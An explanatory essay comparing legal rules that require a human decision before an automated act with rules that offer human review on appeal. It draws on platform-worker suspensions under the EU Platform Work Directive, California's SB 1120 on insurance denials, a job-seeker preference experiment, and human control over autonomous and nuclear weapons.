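# Human Decision Before the Act and Human Review on Appeal as Two Ways of Reserving Decisions to People

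## Two points at which a rule can require a human

Companies and public bodies use automated systems to make or prepare decisions about credit, welfare, housing, immigration and work. Legislators who want to keep people involved in these decisions have mostly required this at one of two points. A rule can require a *prior human decision*, which means an act cannot take effect until a person has decided on it. The EU's Platform Work Directive requires this for suspending a worker's account. Or a rule can allow an automated decision and offer *review on request*, in which a person re-examines the decision if the individual affected asks. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, guarantees a right of this kind in some of the cases where it permits solely automated decisions.

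Machines and people both make mistakes under either rule, so a natural way to compare the rules is by *correctability*, the ability to find and reverse wrong decisions and to change the process that produced them. Much of the comparison depends on who has to act to correct an error and how long the error lasts until then.

### The stages of a decision

Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, treat an automated decision as a process that begins well before the software runs. Their stages run from commissioning a system, through building and using the model, to investigating what it did. Comparing the two kinds of rule is easier if the later stages are divided into smaller steps: data, machine output, human decision (if a rule requires one), effect, notice, contest, review, remedy, and change to the system.

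Ines, an invented courier, delivers meals by bicycle for a platform that pays by distance. The bridge on her usual route closes for repairs, so for a week she rides an extra two kilometres per trip. The platform's map still shows the bridge as open, so the data are wrong before any software assesses her. A fraud-detection model compares the distance she rode with the distance on the map, scores her trips as padded and recommends suspending her.

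Real platforms have used similar triggers. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber about €825 million for automatically suspending drivers in Europe between 2018 and 2022. Sterling reports for Reuters, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, that the grounds for suspicion included taking unnecessary detours to inflate fares and accepting trips, supposedly without intending to complete them.

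### The courier under a prior human decision

The recommendation goes into an employee's queue, and Ines keeps riding and earning while it waits. If the employee rejects it, the error never takes effect. Ines doesn't have to do anything, and she may never learn of the error. If the employee approves it, her account locks. If the rule requires only this one human decision, nobody has a duty to look again, and the suspension lasts until someone at the platform happens to review it.

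Whether the employee catches the error depends largely on what she can see. She has Ines's GPS trace and the same faulty map, which makes Ines's route look like an unnecessary detour. Ines knows about the bridge closure, and some rules would let her explain it before she is deactivated. According to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights*, companies in that city must let the worker take part in an investigation and must give 14 days' notice before deactivation, except for egregious misconduct. Washington State's rule for rideshare drivers requires notice only at the time of deactivation, according to the Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Driver Resource Center and Deactivation Protections*, so a driver's explanation may come after the income has stopped.

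### The courier under review on request

Here no employee stands between the recommendation and its effect. The account locks the same minute, and from then on correction depends on Ines.

Ines first has to learn what happened and why. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026), on gig work in India, describes one-line "policy violation" banners with no evidence, and appeals that workers can reach only through several taps, with unclear deadlines. A banner reading "fraudulent activity" would give her no reason to mention a bridge. If she contests the suspension, she needs a reviewer who can overturn it. Human Rights Watch's *The Gig Trap* (2025) found that US platform workers generally had to appeal through the app or by email to call-centre staff with little authority to reverse the original decision. Legal rights do not always guarantee a reviewer with that authority. *Conceptualising Contestability*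 (2021) notes that the GDPR's right to contest leaves open how the deciding organisation should carry out its review.

*FareShare* (Rao, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) follows the whole process through to the remedy in Washington State, where a drivers' union represents people who have lost their accounts. Union staff interview the driver for up to an hour, ask the company for its reasons, negotiate, and go to arbitration if negotiation fails. To calculate lost pay, they add up the driver's earnings over the 12 weeks before the deactivation, divide by 84, and multiply by the number of days lost. If Ines had earned €4,200 in her last 12 weeks and lost 30 days, the platform would owe her €1,500 before interest. Staff told Rao and colleagues that drivers who are completely locked out sometimes cannot open the earnings statements needed for this calculation.

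The error stays in force for the sum of all these delays, and reports of their length vary widely. Burcea's *Real stories of unfair deactivation* relays Uber's statement that it resolves 99% of appeals within three days, but also describes a DoorDash courier who failed a face check and waited three months. The Columbian's *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations* reports a median suspension of 111 days for drivers in a University of Washington study who eventually got their accounts back. Burcea's summary of what appears to be the same study gives 41 days once a driver had representation, down from 11 weeks; the figures may be measured from different starting points. None of these figures covers couriers who never appeal, for whom the error has no end date.

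A rule can shorten the wait by giving the contest *suspensive effect*, which means that a contested decision does not apply until the review is over. Ines would then ride again from the day she files. The disadvantage for the platform is that couriers who do pad their trips can also file and ride during the review.

### A gate and a switch

People commonly say that both rules put "a human in the loop". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by the human's causal role. A human is *constitutive* of a decision process if the process cannot effectively produce a decision without that person's contribution. A human is *corrective* if the process produces decisions by default and the person, from outside it, can prevent, modify or override them. The paper compares the two roles to a gate and a switch, respectively.

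The quickest way to tell a mandatory sign-off from a veto window is to ask what happens if the human does nothing. If the employee has gone home ill, a mandatory sign-off leaves the recommendation waiting, and Ines keeps her account. Under a veto window, the employee has two hours to stop the suspension before the software carries it out, so Ines loses her account. The screen and the employee are the same, but doing nothing has the opposite result. Baum and Laux point out that an influential scale of automation levels puts approval and veto on neighbouring steps, as if a veto were just a little more automated than an approval. In their view, the human's role changes in kind between those steps.

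An employee who signs off is constitutive, however routine the signature, because the suspension could not have taken effect without it. An employee who watches during the veto window and does not stop the suspension makes no causal difference to it. Baum and Laux still do not call such watching idle, because she would have stopped the suspension if it had been plainly wrong.

The labels describe only the human's position in the process. Somebody who clicks "approve" on every recommendation is still a gate, but *meaningful human involvement* requires the authority, information and time to reach a different result. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared corrective human may protect people better than a constitutive one who rubber-stamps. That is plausible as an argument about structure, but only evidence can show how often real people in either position catch a wrong recommendation.

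The Uber dispute is partly about whether people who review a suspension afterwards count as human involvement in the decision. The Dutch authority treated the suspensions as automated decisions because it found that no human had intervened in making them, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that received the drivers' complaint. Sterling reports Uber's response that its policies include human reviews and chances for drivers to dispute a suspension, that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it did not make them permanent without human review. For the temporary suspensions, much of that defence relies on people who act after the account has been locked. Uber has appealed.

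### Where an appeal belongs

Baum and Laux also sort corrective humans by when they can act. In the *synchronous* mode, the person can step in before the individual output takes effect, as in a veto window. Elapsed time doesn't matter, so if a platform held all suspensions until a Friday meeting, they would still call the review synchronous, "with latency". In the *asynchronous* mode, the person reads logs or audits afterwards and adjusts the system or has it retrained. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of people overseeing an AI system, places its own periodic reviews in this class. In the *anticipatory* mode, people set limits in advance, such as a rule that software may never suspend a courier on distance alone.

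An appeal does not fit well into any of the three modes. Ines's reviewer acts after the suspension has taken effect, so the review is not synchronous. Baum and Laux define asynchronous review as aimed at the system's future behaviour, but Ines wants this suspension lifted. They also write, about boundary cases, that whether a human counts as constitutive or corrective depends on where one draws the limits of the decision process. If the appeal is treated as a separate process, it has its own input (the file, plus what Ines knows about the bridge) and its own output (uphold or reinstate), which it cannot produce without the reviewer. On this view, an appeal is better described as a second decision, made by a person, on whether the machine's decision should stand.

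Review on request is therefore also a right to a human decision, but the decision comes later and only for people who ask. The reviewer can be as hurried as the employee who signs off, and as prone to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. The differences are that Ines is out of work while she waits and that the reviewer has heard from her.

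### Review that nobody asked for

A platform can also re-examine suspensions without waiting for a complaint, which is called *automatic review*. It can cover every case or a sample. If an employee re-examines every suspension within two days, Ines does not have to find a form or understand a banner, and if the employee spots the error, it lasts at most two days.

Under sampling, reviewers instead reopen files chosen at random. Suppose the platform suspends 2,000 couriers in a month, including Ines, and reviewers reopen 100 of their files. Ines has a one in twenty chance that hers is among them. If the reviewers find 12 wrong suspensions, those 12 couriers get their accounts back, and the platform can estimate that 12% of its suspensions, or about 240, are wrong. With a sample this small, the true share could easily lie anywhere between 7% and 20%.

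Contested cases cannot provide that estimate, because the couriers who appeal are not a random sample. These cases also leave out every error in a courier's favour, since a courier who pads her trips and is missed by the model has no reason to ask for a review.

| Rule | Who must act to correct the error | How long Ines is wrongly suspended |
|---|---|---|
| Prior human decision | The employee who decides | Not at all if the employee rejects the recommendation; indefinitely if the employee approves it |
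| Review on request | Ines, then a reviewer | Until reinstatement; indefinitely if she never files |
| Review on request with suspensive effect | Ines, then a reviewer | Until she files, if the reviewer then agrees with her |
| Automatic review of every case | A reviewer | Until the reviewer reaches her file and sees the error |
| Automatic review of a sample | A reviewer, if the sample includes her | Indefinitely, in most cases |

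### Correcting a case and correcting a system

Reinstating Ines still leaves the bridge closure off the map. Correctability therefore has two levels. *Case correction* means finding and reversing a wrong decision, and *system correction* means changing the process that made it. Cobbe and colleagues draw a similar line between reviewing individual decisions and reviewing the whole process, and they stress that faults often originate outside the model, in a system's purpose or its builders' assumptions. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, assign the two jobs to different people. In their example, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient, while a system designer watches for declining performance across many tasks and eventually retrains the model.

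A rule can easily correct individual cases without fixing the cause of the error. The reviewer believes Ines and unlocks her account, but the map stays as it was, and the next week the model flags her again, along with every colleague who takes the same route. Requiring a human decision before the act has the same weakness. An employee can reject the same mistaken recommendation forty times, but the model will keep making it unless somebody counts the rejections and reports them to whoever maintains the map. If the platform did not log which version of the map the model used, even a diligent reviewer may see that Ines is innocent without finding out why the software flagged her.

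An organization can also correct its system without correcting the decisions it has already made. An auditor notices a cluster of suspensions near the river, has the map updated, and reports the problem as solved, while the couriers who lost their accounts before the update remain locked out. Uber's drivers, who complained in 2020, are in a similar position over money. By October 2026, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, the company had stopped the practices that the Dutch authority found unlawful. The fine does not repay lost fares, and Sterling reports that a Swiss digital-rights group that had helped the drivers was still preparing a class action for compensation.

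## The case for a human decision before the act

Supporters of a prior human decision can cite the case of Uber's drivers. If someone at Uber had looked at the evidence and decided not to lock a driver's account, that driver would have had no lost fares to claim. Trade unions, Human Rights Watch and legislators in Brussels and California all make similar arguments.

EU legislators chose to go beyond the GDPR's right to contest when they wrote the Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024). In recital 48, one of the numbered paragraphs that give the reasons for the law, they acknowledge that people subject to solely automated decisions can already demand human intervention and contest the result. But they reason that losing an account is so serious for a platform worker that a human should always make that decision.

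### Who has to put the error right

When review happens only on request, the person harmed has to notice the error, work out what went wrong, file an appeal and wait. West Hawaii Today's *New California law prohibits using AI* (2025) quotes Josh Becker, a California state senator who wrote a 2024 law on health insurance denials, as saying that US health insurers denied more than 49 million claims in 2021 and that customers appealed less than 0.2% of them. That is fewer than 100,000 appeals. The figure covers both justified and unjustified denials, so it does not show how many wrongly refused patients gave up. But if only one denial in a hundred was wrong, there were about five wrong denials for every appeal of any kind.

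Small losses are especially hard to recover. *The Platform Work Directive* (Wray, 2026), a guide written for the European Trade Union Confederation, gives the example of a worker whom a platform wrongly suspends for three days. Going to court may cost the worker more than the lost pay, which for Ines would be €150 at €50 a day.

The harm also starts straight away. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), writing for Human Rights Watch in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, argue that workers can lose their income overnight when an app deactivates them. In the organisation's survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. These figures rely on workers' own accounts, and a deactivated worker can't always know whether a person was involved. The survey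 also doesn't show how many of the workers who were never cleared had done nothing wrong. Rules on military force apply the same argument to the most extreme case, because a person who has been killed can't appeal.

Requiring a person to decide before the act moves the work of checking to the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system. The platform has to pay an employee to check every proposed suspension, whether or not the courier would have complained. The check helps Ines only if the employee catches the error.

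### Who answers for it

Supporters also want somebody to be responsible. According to *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, this is difficult with automated systems because several parties develop, deploy and use them, and the systems can learn and behave unpredictably. In Ines's case, one company might have supplied the map, another might have trained the model, and the platform would have chosen the score at which it suspends people. Each could blame the others. If the law required a prior human decision, at least one person would have had her file and approved the suspension before the account was locked. Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, a paper on software for distributing humanitarian aid, wants a human to make the final decision because one can ask a human "why?".

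A reviewer who upholds a suspension on appeal also answers for it, so responsibility alone does not require the human to come first. The order matters because, with only a right to review, no individual ever has to answer for the suspensions that nobody contests. Requiring a human decision beforehand also carries a risk, since the employee who makes it may be blamed for a system she did not design and cannot change.

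A related argument is that people are owed a decision by a person. Becker's remark that an algorithm can't fully understand a patient's medical history is mostly about accuracy, and better software could prove it wrong. Tanya Spirtos, president of the California Medical Association, came closer to this argument in a statement published by the California Senate, which said that AI should never replace a physician's "expertise and compassion". Compassion would still matter if the software made no mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, cite earlier studies in which people affected by algorithmic decisions talked about dignity and not wanting to be reduced to a data point.

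A signature from someone who spends twenty seconds on Ines's file and never speaks to her seems to show her little respect. An appeal in which she can explain about the bridge may treat her better. Wang and colleagues also cite older experiments in which having a say made people judge a process as fairer, even when it came too late to change the decision. The dignity argument therefore supports hearing from the person affected at least as strongly as it supports having a human decide before the act.

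The arguments from responsibility and dignity do not depend on human deciders catching errors. They may be good reasons for a law, but they are not evidence that it improves correctability. To show that, supporters need the claims about burden and immediate harm, which depend on the *catch rate*, the share of wrong machine recommendations that the human rejects.

### What the Platform Work Directive requires

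Article 10(5) of the Directive allows only a human being to decide to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or to make any other equally detrimental decision. The rule protects self-employed couriers as well as employees. Ines's platform could still use its model to score her trips and recommend a suspension.

The sentence does not specify what the employee must know or how long she must spend on the file. Article 10(2) is more demanding, requiring platforms to provide enough staff to oversee automated decisions, with the competence, training and authority to override them. Platforms may not dismiss or discipline these staff for doing this job. But read literally, these guarantees cover the people who oversee and evaluate the systems, who may not include the employee working through the suspension queue. A platform could try to satisfy Article 10(5) with an untrained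 junior employee working to a daily quota. Because the Directive sets only minimum standards, national legislators can prevent this by extending the same conditions to whoever takes the decision.

According to Wray, a European Commission expert group describes the oversight in Article 10 as "human-on-the-loop", meaning people monitor the system and intervene where necessary but do not control every decision. In Baum and Laux's terms, these overseers are corrective, whereas Article 10(5) makes the human constitutive only for decisions that can cause people to lose their work.

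Article 11 then adds a right to contest decisions. Platforms must explain any decision that an automated system took or supported, and name a contact person the worker can discuss it with. For a suspension, a refusal to pay or a similarly serious decision, the worker must also get written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. If she asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to send a substantiated written reply. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay adequate compensation.

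| Provision | What the platform's staff must do | What starts it | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 10(1) and (2) | Oversee automated decisions and evaluate their effects at least every two years | Nothing; the duty is standing | Closest to automatic review |
| Article 10(5) | Decide whether to restrict, suspend or terminate | A proposed suspension or similar measure | Prior human decision |
| Article 11(1) | Explain the decision and, if it is serious, give written reasons | The decision itself or a worker's question | Notice |
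| Article 11(2) and (3) | Reply within two weeks and rectify infringements | The worker's request | Review on request |

The Directive therefore uses both forms. If Ines contests her suspension, people at the platform will have considered it twice. The legislature presumably required the second review because it did not expect the first decision to catch every error.

For many other decisions, review is the only human safeguard. If software refuses to pay Ines for a single trip, she can demand reasons and a review, but a person has to decide beforehand only if the loss counts as equivalent to a suspension. Review can also address harm that no identifiable decision caused, where a rule about who must decide is hard to apply. Recital 49 says the right to an explanation also covers "the lack of a decision", and Wray takes this to include shadow-banning, where a worker's account stays open but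 the platform stops offering her jobs.

Article 11 also has gaps. A request for review does not suspend the platform's decision, so Ines would remain locked out while the platform considered her request. The article does not require a different employee to carry out the review, and it excludes workers who count as business users under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms. Wray would add an independent body to settle disputes that remain after the review. Article 18 requires member states to provide access to impartial dispute resolution but leaves the design to them.

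Two of the deadlines fit together poorly because they start on different dates. The platform has two weeks from the worker's request to reply, but two weeks from the adoption of the original decision to rectify an infringement. If the platform suspends Ines on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March, the reply is due by 24 March but the correction is due by 15 March. A worker who needs more than a fortnight to find help would file after the deadline for correcting the error had passed. Under Recital 49, rectification should happen without undue delay, with no fixed period mentioned, which suggests that legislators did not mean errors to go uncorrected when a worker files late. National laws will have to make this clear.

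### Four states on time

The Directive gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. In *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, published the next day by the Brussels news outlet EUobserver, Stawiska (2026) reported that all but four had missed it. Haász (2026) relays the details in Hungarian in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. The four are Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. About ten more had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already met parts of the Directive.

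Germany is among the countries furthest behind. A day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli listed it with Denmark among eight countries that had not published a draft law. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, had called on the federal government to present a bill in time (Bronowicka and Kocher, *Employees without Employers*, 2026). France's labour minister had already said that the country would be late. On deadline day, the Commission urged governments to transpose the Directive "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026).

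Governments that are late in putting the directive into national law risk fines from the EU's Court of Justice. Simet and Bacciarelli note that the court ordered Germany to pay €34 million over its late law on whistleblowers. Such fines do little for a courier in Berlin, because a directive binds governments, and a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company until national law contains the rule. For now, most platform workers in the EU have the GDPR's safeguards and whatever their own country already provides. It is also too early for evidence on how Article 10(5) works in practice.

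### When only a refusal needs a person

The Directive requires a prior human decision only for taking work away from Ines. Software may open her account, offer her jobs and restore her access without anybody's approval.

Becker's law, California's SB 1120, applies a similar idea to health insurance. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 28 September 2024 and it took effect the following January, according to the law firm Fenwick's briefing, *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*. It covers decisions on medical necessity, meaning whether a patient needs the treatment a doctor has requested. Under its central provision, quoted by the law firm Proskauer (2024), AI tools may not "deny, delay or modify" care on those grounds. The word "modify" matters because an insurer can appear to grant a request while refusing part of it, for instance by approving six days in hospital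 when the doctor asked for ten. A wilful violation by a health plan would be a crime, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill (2025).

The law is unclear on whether software may approve treatment without a clinician. Its list of things that software may not do omits approving, which suggests that only a denial needs a clinician. But Proskauer also quotes a sentence under which only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed professional may make "a determination of medical necessity", and an automatic approval could count as one. *AI in Medicine* (2024), from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, describes the law as restricting the use of AI to approve or deny treatment. It adds that the law is in line with recent federal guidance for Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run version of the US public insurance for older people.

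An analysis by the California Assembly describes rules that, before SB 1120, already let a licensed professional approve, modify, delay or deny a request. SB 1120 is meant to stop insurers from letting software take over that role. The bill's sponsor said in the California Medical Association's *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024) that AI is a useful tool but "should not be the final say".

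A one-sided rule is attractive because it uses human time where a mistake hurts the applicant. Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests and its software would refuse 1,500. Clinicians read 1,500 files instead of 10,000, so they can spend more than six times as long on each. The other 8,500 patients get an immediate answer. The rule also gives the insurer a reason to approve borderline requests, because each refusal takes some staff time and each approval takes almost none.

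The drawback of having clinicians review only proposed refusals is that nobody looks for wrong approvals. The insurer and its other customers pay for those, and the patients who benefit won't report them. The clinicians can tell the software's maintainers that it is too strict, but they can't learn whether it is also too lenient, and appeals don't reveal this either.

Waiting is also different for a patient, who goes without the requested treatment, than for Ines, who keeps working while her file is in the queue. SB 1120 forbids software to delay care, but a backlog of files awaiting a clinician delays it just as effectively, including for patients whose requests the software wrongly proposed to refuse. A prior human decision protects people from losing something they already have. It also protects people asking for something new from a formal refusal, but the delay may hurt them almost as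 much.

Humanitarian aid raises a further problem, because the budget is fixed and approving one household means refusing another lower down the list. Nowak's AllotNet, a model for ranking households that need help, scores them, plans how to spend the budget and builds a queue for a human to review, under the rule that "It may not reject anyone on its own." Suppose there is money for 300 households out of 1,000, and the model ranks a family 900th. If the reviewer works down from the top until the money runs out, the family gets nothing, although neither the model nor the reviewer rejected it.

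Nowak cites an evaluation of Novissi, a cash programme in Togo that used mobile-phone data to find the poorest households. The programme missed 53% of the rural households it was meant to reach. To correct such errors, a reviewer would have to read files far down the ranking as well as those at the top. AllotNet gives the reviewer some means to do this, including scores whose weights she can read and change, but Nowak explicitly does not treat human oversight as a guarantee. Nowak has so far trained the model only on an invented population, so nobody knows how aid workers would use the queue.

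### What job seekers chose

Wang and colleagues tested whether people want a human in the decision because a human might correct errors. They recruited 1,919 US job seekers through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each person chose eight times between two hiring systems, picking the one they would prefer to be evaluated by.

The researchers described every system by six features and set each at random. The AI decided alone, screened applicants before a human decided among those who passed, or made suggestions to a human who decided. The system wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants. The other four features were each either present or absent: an explanation, the option of a human evaluation from the start, a human re-review after a rejection (the appeal), and an independent audit for bias. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could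 estimate how much each one changed the probability that people would choose a system, averaged over the others.

| Change to the hiring system | Rise in the probability of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 0.287 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 0.257 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 0.285 |
| Appeal to a human | 0.156 |
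| Human evaluation available from the start | 0.129 |
| Explanation | 0.128 |
| Independent bias audit | 0.068 |

Taken together, the two arrangements with a human raised the probability by 27.2 percentage points. This effect is statistically indistinguishable from that of cutting wrongful rejections by two thirds and much larger than that of an appeal, so the job seekers' ranking agrees with that of the trade unions and Human Rights Watch.

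Their reasons are less obvious. People did not value appeals more when the system wrongly rejected 30% of qualified applicants than when it wrongly rejected 10%, even though there were three times as many mistakes to correct. This suggests they did not want appeals only to correct errors. The value they placed on appeals changed by no more than 3 percentage points across this range, and Wang and colleagues had decided before looking at the data that a change of up to 5 points would count as negligible. The value of the bias audit and of the option to start with a human did not rise either.

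The value of human involvement did not rise with the error rate and may have fallen. It was 28.5 points at an error rate of 10%, 28.9 at 20% and 23.9 at 30%. The decline was slightly too large for the researchers to call negligible, but it was not statistically significant in an alternative model, so the evidence for it is weak.

Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants may value procedure partly for its own sake, which fits the argument from dignity. But they point out that respondents may instead have doubted that appeals work well in a system that makes many mistakes, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. No system in the experiment had an error rate below 10%, so the results don't show what people would want from one that was almost always right.

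The clearest sign that these preferences do not track correctability comes from the arrangement in which AI screens first. The software rejects some applicants by itself, and the human sees only those who pass, so the human cannot help anyone wrongly screened out. This reverses the one-sided rule, since the machine may refuse and only a person may approve. Respondents still valued this arrangement at 0.257, only 3 points less than a human who receives suggestions, and the gap did not widen as wrongful rejections became more common. Some may not have noticed the difference, and others may have liked the idea that a person made the final choice.

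The experiment is good evidence about what makes a system acceptable. People valued an appeal even when a human was already deciding, perhaps slightly more than when the AI decided alone, so they do not seem to regard one as a replacement for the other. That supports a law like the Platform Work Directive, which provides both. But respondents chose between descriptions. They never learned whether the human had the time or authority to disagree with the software, and appealing required no effort or waiting. The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate a catch rate, an *appeal rate* (the share of adverse decisions that people contest) or a *reversal rate* (the share of contested decisions that review overturns). People can want a right of appeal and still hardly use it, as Becker's figures on insurance claims suggest.

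## Rules on military force and nuclear weapons

A right of appeal cannot help a person killed by a mistaken missile strike, because an appeal can neither suspend the strike nor undo the death. People therefore have to correct errors in individual cases before the weapon hits. Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong, and the officers who check them catch only 30% of the errors. Their check prevents six mistaken strikes, none of which an appeal could have prevented. Even a weak check beforehand is better than an appeal here, which is not obviously true for decisions about welfare payments or couriers' accounts.

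That comparison assumes that the number of strikes stays the same, but a rule that a human must decide on each target does not limit the number of targets. If the software lets a military hit 1,000 targets in the time it once needed for 200, and the error rate and catch rate stay the same, the military will carry out five times as many mistaken strikes in that time.

Waiting for a human is sometimes the more dangerous choice. Ines stays at work if an employee does nothing about her file, but a ship may be lost if a sailor doesn't respond to an incoming missile. Navies therefore use guns that can fire on incoming missiles by default. Baum and Laux's term "switch", rather than "gate", fits the operator who watches these guns and can stop them.

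### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive allows weapons that choose their own targets, although people often take it to mean that a human must approve every strike. It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

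The US government lets the meaning of "appropriate" vary with the weapon and the situation, according to a primer by the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress. Human judgment in this sense means that people are involved in deciding "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be employed", and it does not require manual control. According to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, the directive's 2012 version did not require a "human in the loop" either, and the phrase appeared nowhere in the department's policy (*DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*).

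Most of the directive's requirements apply long before a strike. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development starts and again before troops receive it. Developers must test it under realistic conditions, and again if its behaviour changes, for instance through machine learning. The weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off the attack or get instructions from the operator. Some supervised systems that defend ships and bases against missiles are exempt from review by senior officials, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent.

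A similar rule for couriers would let the platform's directors test the fraud model, limit it to one city for one week and switch it on. People would then have exercised a good deal of judgment over suspensions in general, which Baum and Laux would call anticipatory control. The directors would have decided beforehand to use the model, but nobody would have read Ines's file or decided to suspend her before she lost her account.

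The 2023 directive was still current when the US and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the secretary of defense until 3 September to update the directive and required a review every year after that. While the update was pending, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued that the definitions should be tightened because officials and commentators routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

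### Nuclear weapons

The commitments on nuclear weapons are narrower, but they state more firmly who decides. According to the White House, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024. A month later the US Congress passed the defence authorisation act for 2025. Section 1638 states as US policy that the use of AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

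Requiring a positive human action means that no missile launches if the people who must act do nothing. A person who activated a weapon hours earlier could satisfy the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", but section 1638 describes people who carry out a specific decision by the president.

A court could not enforce either text as a ban. The Lima statement is a political commitment with no means of verification, and section 1638 only states what AI "should not" do. The Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it would allow software to assess whether an attack is under way. A president with minutes to respond depends almost entirely on that assessment. Section 1638 covers one part of the information chain, the validation of messages from command authorities. The Biden administration had made a broader commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review,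 to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decisions.

The difference matters because a human can catch an error at the warning stage. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he did not expect the United States to start a nuclear war with so few missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Like Ines with her bridge, Petrov knew something that was not part of the machine's calculation. But he was judging a warning and had no authority to launch, so a promise to keep only the launch decision under human control would not have protected his role. One case is also weak evidence of how often other officers would have done the same.

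### What the Red Cross wants

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its legal argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) starts from the fact that the person activating such a weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when, or where. This is because the weapon fires when its sensors detect something that matches a general profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle.

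Existing laws of war require attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions. The ICRC argues that humans cannot delegate these judgments to a machine. A commander who activates an autonomous weapon would therefore have to judge in advance every strike it might carry out, across the whole area and for as long as it is active. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits on targets, place and time. A commander could probably do it for an isolated radar station over the next hour, but it is hard to see how one could for a city over the next week.

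The limits depend partly on the kind of target. A tank or a warship is a military objective by nature and will still be one when the weapon arrives. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts this with a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to ordinary service before the strike. The ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature, and would prohibit any weapons triggered by the presence of people.

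Its reasons for the second rule include protecting soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Surrender is the closest thing to an appeal in combat. A soldier who raises his hands is asking the person with the weapon to reconsider, and the law requires that person to accept the surrender. A weapon that fires at human heat signatures may be unable to recognise the surrender, and the commander who activated it is not there to see it. Even a careful human decision at activation does not solve this problem, because the facts that should change the decision come later.

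The ICRC regards mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, since the victim's presence sets them off. It cites anti-personnel mines as a precedent because states first restricted them and later banned them fully. The remaining proposals are less radical than they may sound because, by the ICRC's account, militaries use most autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, usually where there are no civilians, and almost always with an operator who can intervene.

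### The talks in Geneva

States have discussed autonomous weapons for 12 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus. By December 2025, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to a United Nations transcript, the experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, with a set of elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature".

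Supporters of a treaty thought the draft was good enough to start from. The ICRC supported paragraph 36, which requires human judgement and control and lists practical measures, but regretted that negotiators had dropped a restriction to objectives that are military by nature. Human Rights Watch (2026) asked states to keep paragraph 36 and to adopt the text as it stood or a stronger one. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign of non-governmental organisations, said that willing states should make legal rules without the others if necessary.

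Russia and the United States opposed a new binding instrument, arguing that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March. The law of war does already forbid indiscriminate attacks, whatever the technology, and in a 2018 paper for the same talks the US argued that autonomy could make strikes more precise and spare civilians. Supporters of a new instrument answer that the law places duties on states and individuals, and that it may be unclear who has breached those duties when a machine selected the target.

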